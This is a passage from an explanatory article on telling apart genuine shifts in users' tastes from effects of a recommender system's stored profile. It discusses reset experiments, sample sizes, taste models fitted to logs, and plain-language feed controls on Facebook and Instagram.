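A new taste can also be too narrow for a test to detect. For example, someone may have come to love sourdough and nothing else. The platform can therefore test items that are more or less similar to what people watched, such as other bread videos, cakes, general cooking and gardening. If tastes have changed, interest should change most for the most similar items. A similar pattern in the live feed would be weaker evidence, because recommender systems also generalise from one item to similar ones.

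### Separate the person from the profile

A two-by-two experiment manipulates the system's memory directly. For eight weeks, a random half of users get extra baking videos and the other half get their ordinary feeds. The platform then stops the promotion and resets the profiles of a random half of each group to copies saved just before the experiment. Resetting them to blank profiles would also erase years of unrelated information.

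The numbers below are invented. They give baking's share of viewing in the first few days after the reset, under three possible explanations.

| Group | Only the system's memory changed | Only the people changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed, profile kept | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary feed, profile reset | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Extra baking, profile kept | 15% | 13% | 18% |
| Extra baking, profile reset | 9% | 12% | 12% |

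A lasting change in people shows up as a gap between exposed and unexposed people whose profiles were reset. In the last column, this gap is 12 − 9 = 3 points. Among people who kept their profiles, it is 18 − 10 = 8 points, so the other five points depend on the system's memory. The gap disappears after the reset if only the system's memory changed, and stays at three points if only the people changed.

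The ordinary groups are necessary because a reset has its own effect. Here it reduces baking's share by one point even among people who never saw the extra videos, because their profiles are now eight weeks out of date. If we compared only the two exposed groups, we would attribute six points to the system's memory of the promotion instead of five.

Those five points may also include a combined effect of taste and profile. If Ana has come to like baking, a profile that brings her more of it will affect her more than it would affect someone whose taste hasn't changed. To measure the profile's effect alone, the platform could give some unexposed users the profile changes of similar exposed users. Yu and colleagues did something similar by playing news videos in a hidden tab.

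The reset must cover everything the system stores about the person. X's newer ranking model relies mainly on engagement history, so deleting a list of inferred interests would do little unless the platform also removed that history from the model's input. The system also starts learning again immediately. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that after Instagram's reset, later interactions personalise recommendations again. If Ana's taste has changed, her clicks will soon rebuild the profile, so the platform should either measure her viewing within days or stop the profile from updating in the meantime.

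Followed accounts can also matter a lot, as the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows, and Instagram's reset leaves them in place unless the user removes them. A full design would have eight groups, but six are enough for most purposes. In both the exposed and unexposed groups, a third of users keep everything, a third have their profiles reset, and a third have their profiles reset and the accounts they followed during the experiment muted. If the gap left after the reset is three points and muting reduces it to one, two points depended on the new follows. Those two points may still reflect a change of taste, because Ana may have followed a baking account after coming to like baking. A blind choice could help show whether she did.

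An outside auditor cannot restore a saved profile but may be able to approximate a reset. Trattner explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Exposed and unexposed volunteers could both switch to that version. Because it ranks items differently from the usual feed, the auditor would need to compare the two groups with each other rather than compare each person's old and new feeds.

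### How many people the tests need

A common rule for comparing two equal groups is

n ≈ 16/δ² people per group,

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400. Halving the effect quadruples the sample. The average effect of 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found would need about 22,000 people per group.

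In the two-by-two design, if the aim is to detect a lasting change in people, the rule applies to each group with a reset profile. Measuring how much of the effect depends on the system's memory means subtracting one difference from another, and the result has twice the variance of either one. Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes about 3,200 people in each of the four groups, or 12,800 in all.

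These numbers count only people who answer, so a survey with a 20% response rate needs five times as many invitations. Weak delivery of the treatment increases the required sample even more. If only 16% of people see something different because of their assignment, as in the sleep-reminder experiment, the average effect is 16% as large and the sample must be about 39 times as large. Asking the same questions before the experiment can reduce the number of participants needed. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers roughly halves the number.

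### What logs can reveal about hidden tastes

When an experiment is impossible, researchers can fit a hidden-taste model to a platform's logs. The model combines a rule for how recommendations change taste with a rule for how people choose from the items on a screen given their taste. Carroll and colleagues built an estimator that learns how taste changes, but it requires an assumption about how people choose.

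A simple choice rule shows why that assumption matters:

click rate = θ + λd

Here d is 1 if baking is at the top of the screen and 0 if it is lower down, and λ is the push from the top slot. Suppose Ana clicked on 70% of baking videos while they were lower down and has clicked on 90% since they moved to the top. Three explanations fit these figures equally well: her taste stayed at 0.7 and the push is 0.2, her taste rose to 0.8 and the push is 0.1, or her taste rose to 0.9 and the push is zero. All three give every click the same probability, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them, and statisticians call such a model unidentified.

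Changing the screen would show which loop is operating. If the platform randomly varies the position of baking videos within a single day, the difference in clicks measures λ, because Ana's taste is unlikely to change much between morning and evening. If it shows baking videos in the same position in different months, the difference in clicks between months measures the change in θ, provided nothing else about the screen has changed. To find out whether recommendations caused that change, researchers also need to compare people whose past recommendations differed at random.

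Testing a model's predictions is less decisive. It can reveal a choice rule that fits badly, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same clicks. When Carroll and colleagues gave their estimator a wrong choice rule, it predicted simulated users' choices less well, and they suggest using such errors to improve the rule.

Fixed differences between users also make it harder to tell which loop is operating. One test uses the order of people's clicks. Suppose many people see the same screen four times, and we consider only those who click exactly twice. If each person's taste is fixed and each choice is independent, the six possible orders are equally likely, however likely the person is to click. The two clicks are consecutive in three of the six orders, so about half of these people should click twice in a row. If 70% do, fixed tastes cannot be the whole explanation.

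*Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) applies the same principle to more complicated cases. It compares people in a way that removes the influence of their fixed differences, and it allows past choices to affect the conditions people face later, as when a click changes the next screen. But *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) cautions that when a test of this kind rejects fixed tastes, it does not show which other explanation is right. Past choices may affect later ones, people may be changing for other reasons, or a temporary influence such as a bad mood may last through several choices.

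Economists use related methods to study loyalty to supermarket brands. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) estimates how much of that loyalty comes from past purchases rather than lasting preferences. This is easier in one respect than studying recommender systems, because a supermarket does not rearrange its shelves for each customer after every purchase.

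### Match the remedy to the cause

| What the tests find | Likely cause | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The difference ends with the promotion, and blind choices are alike | Prominence on the screen | Correct the data for position and exposure |
| The difference lasts only if people keep their profiles | The system's memory | Give old behaviour less weight, or let users remove an inferred interest |
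| The difference lasts until the platform mutes newly followed accounts | Followed accounts | Help users review the accounts they follow |
| Expected ratings change only for recommended titles | Information | Check that predicted ratings and descriptions are accurate |
| Blind choices differ, even for withheld items | Taste, or possibly habit | Ask whether people welcome the change, and limit changes they do not want |

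Using the wrong remedy can waste effort. Resetting Ana's profile, for example, will not undo a change in her taste, and the system will soon learn the new taste from her clicks.

A platform that wants to leave users' tastes roughly as they were must measure them at the start, not after it suspects a problem. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, in their model, a system that knows a user's initial taste can keep it roughly unchanged with little loss. The total loss, judged by how well items suit that initial taste, grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so going from 100 recommendations to 10,000 roughly doubles it.

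Trattner argues for targeted corrections to the system's memory instead of general resets. If someone pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month even if she reads one related article. He also proposes testing such controls over time, for example by checking whether an excluded topic returns early. That would show whether the control works, but not whether the person's interest in the topic has changed.

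### Whether written instructions reveal taste

In October 2026, Facebook began letting users describe in their own words what they want to see. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post as interesting or uninteresting. Users' descriptions can supply information that clicks cannot. For example, if Ben takes up baking but never sees baking videos, he cannot click on one, but he can now ask for them.

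What users ask for still depends partly on the feed. Facebook infers a list of interests from what people do in the app, then lets them edit it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). People may leave a wrong guess in place because it looks plausible or because they never open the list. Requests are also usually relative to the current feed. Someone who loves baking may ask for less of it after seeing 50 baking videos that week. A request for more may come from someone with only a mild interest whose feed contains no baking at all.

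Even a carefully written instruction describes what a person wants now. If months of recommendations gave Ana her interest in baking, she may sincerely ask for more of it. Her request would be evidence that the interest is real, but it would not show where it came from. People may also ask for what they think they ought to watch, which is closer to an ideal preference than to the taste behind their everyday choices.

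The response to an instruction is harder to interpret than the instruction itself. Facebook gives newly added interests extra weight for a limited period, so a rise in viewing may reflect that added prominence. Trattner notes that Meta also combines instructions with its existing signals, so the resulting feed still depends partly on past behaviour. Labelling mistakes also add noise. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reviewer added snowboarding as a topic, and the first clip to appear was labelled snowboarding but showed skiing.

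*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a research tool for the social network Bluesky in which users first describe what they want from a feed, then choose its sources, what it should include or leave out, and its ranking priorities. This reverses the usual order, because the user's first description is not an edit to a list of inferred interests. Later revisions, however, respond to what the feed has shown.

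Written instructions would be most useful as part of a randomised experiment. Before and after the period of extra exposure, all participants could write a description of their ideal feed, with no suggested topics and no effect on their recommendations. Readers who did not know each participant's group could then score the descriptions. If the exposed group began asking for baking more often, that would suggest that what they want had changed, especially if their blind choices changed too. The instructions people already give platforms are weaker evidence, because those who write them have chosen to do so and are often reacting to a feed they want to change.
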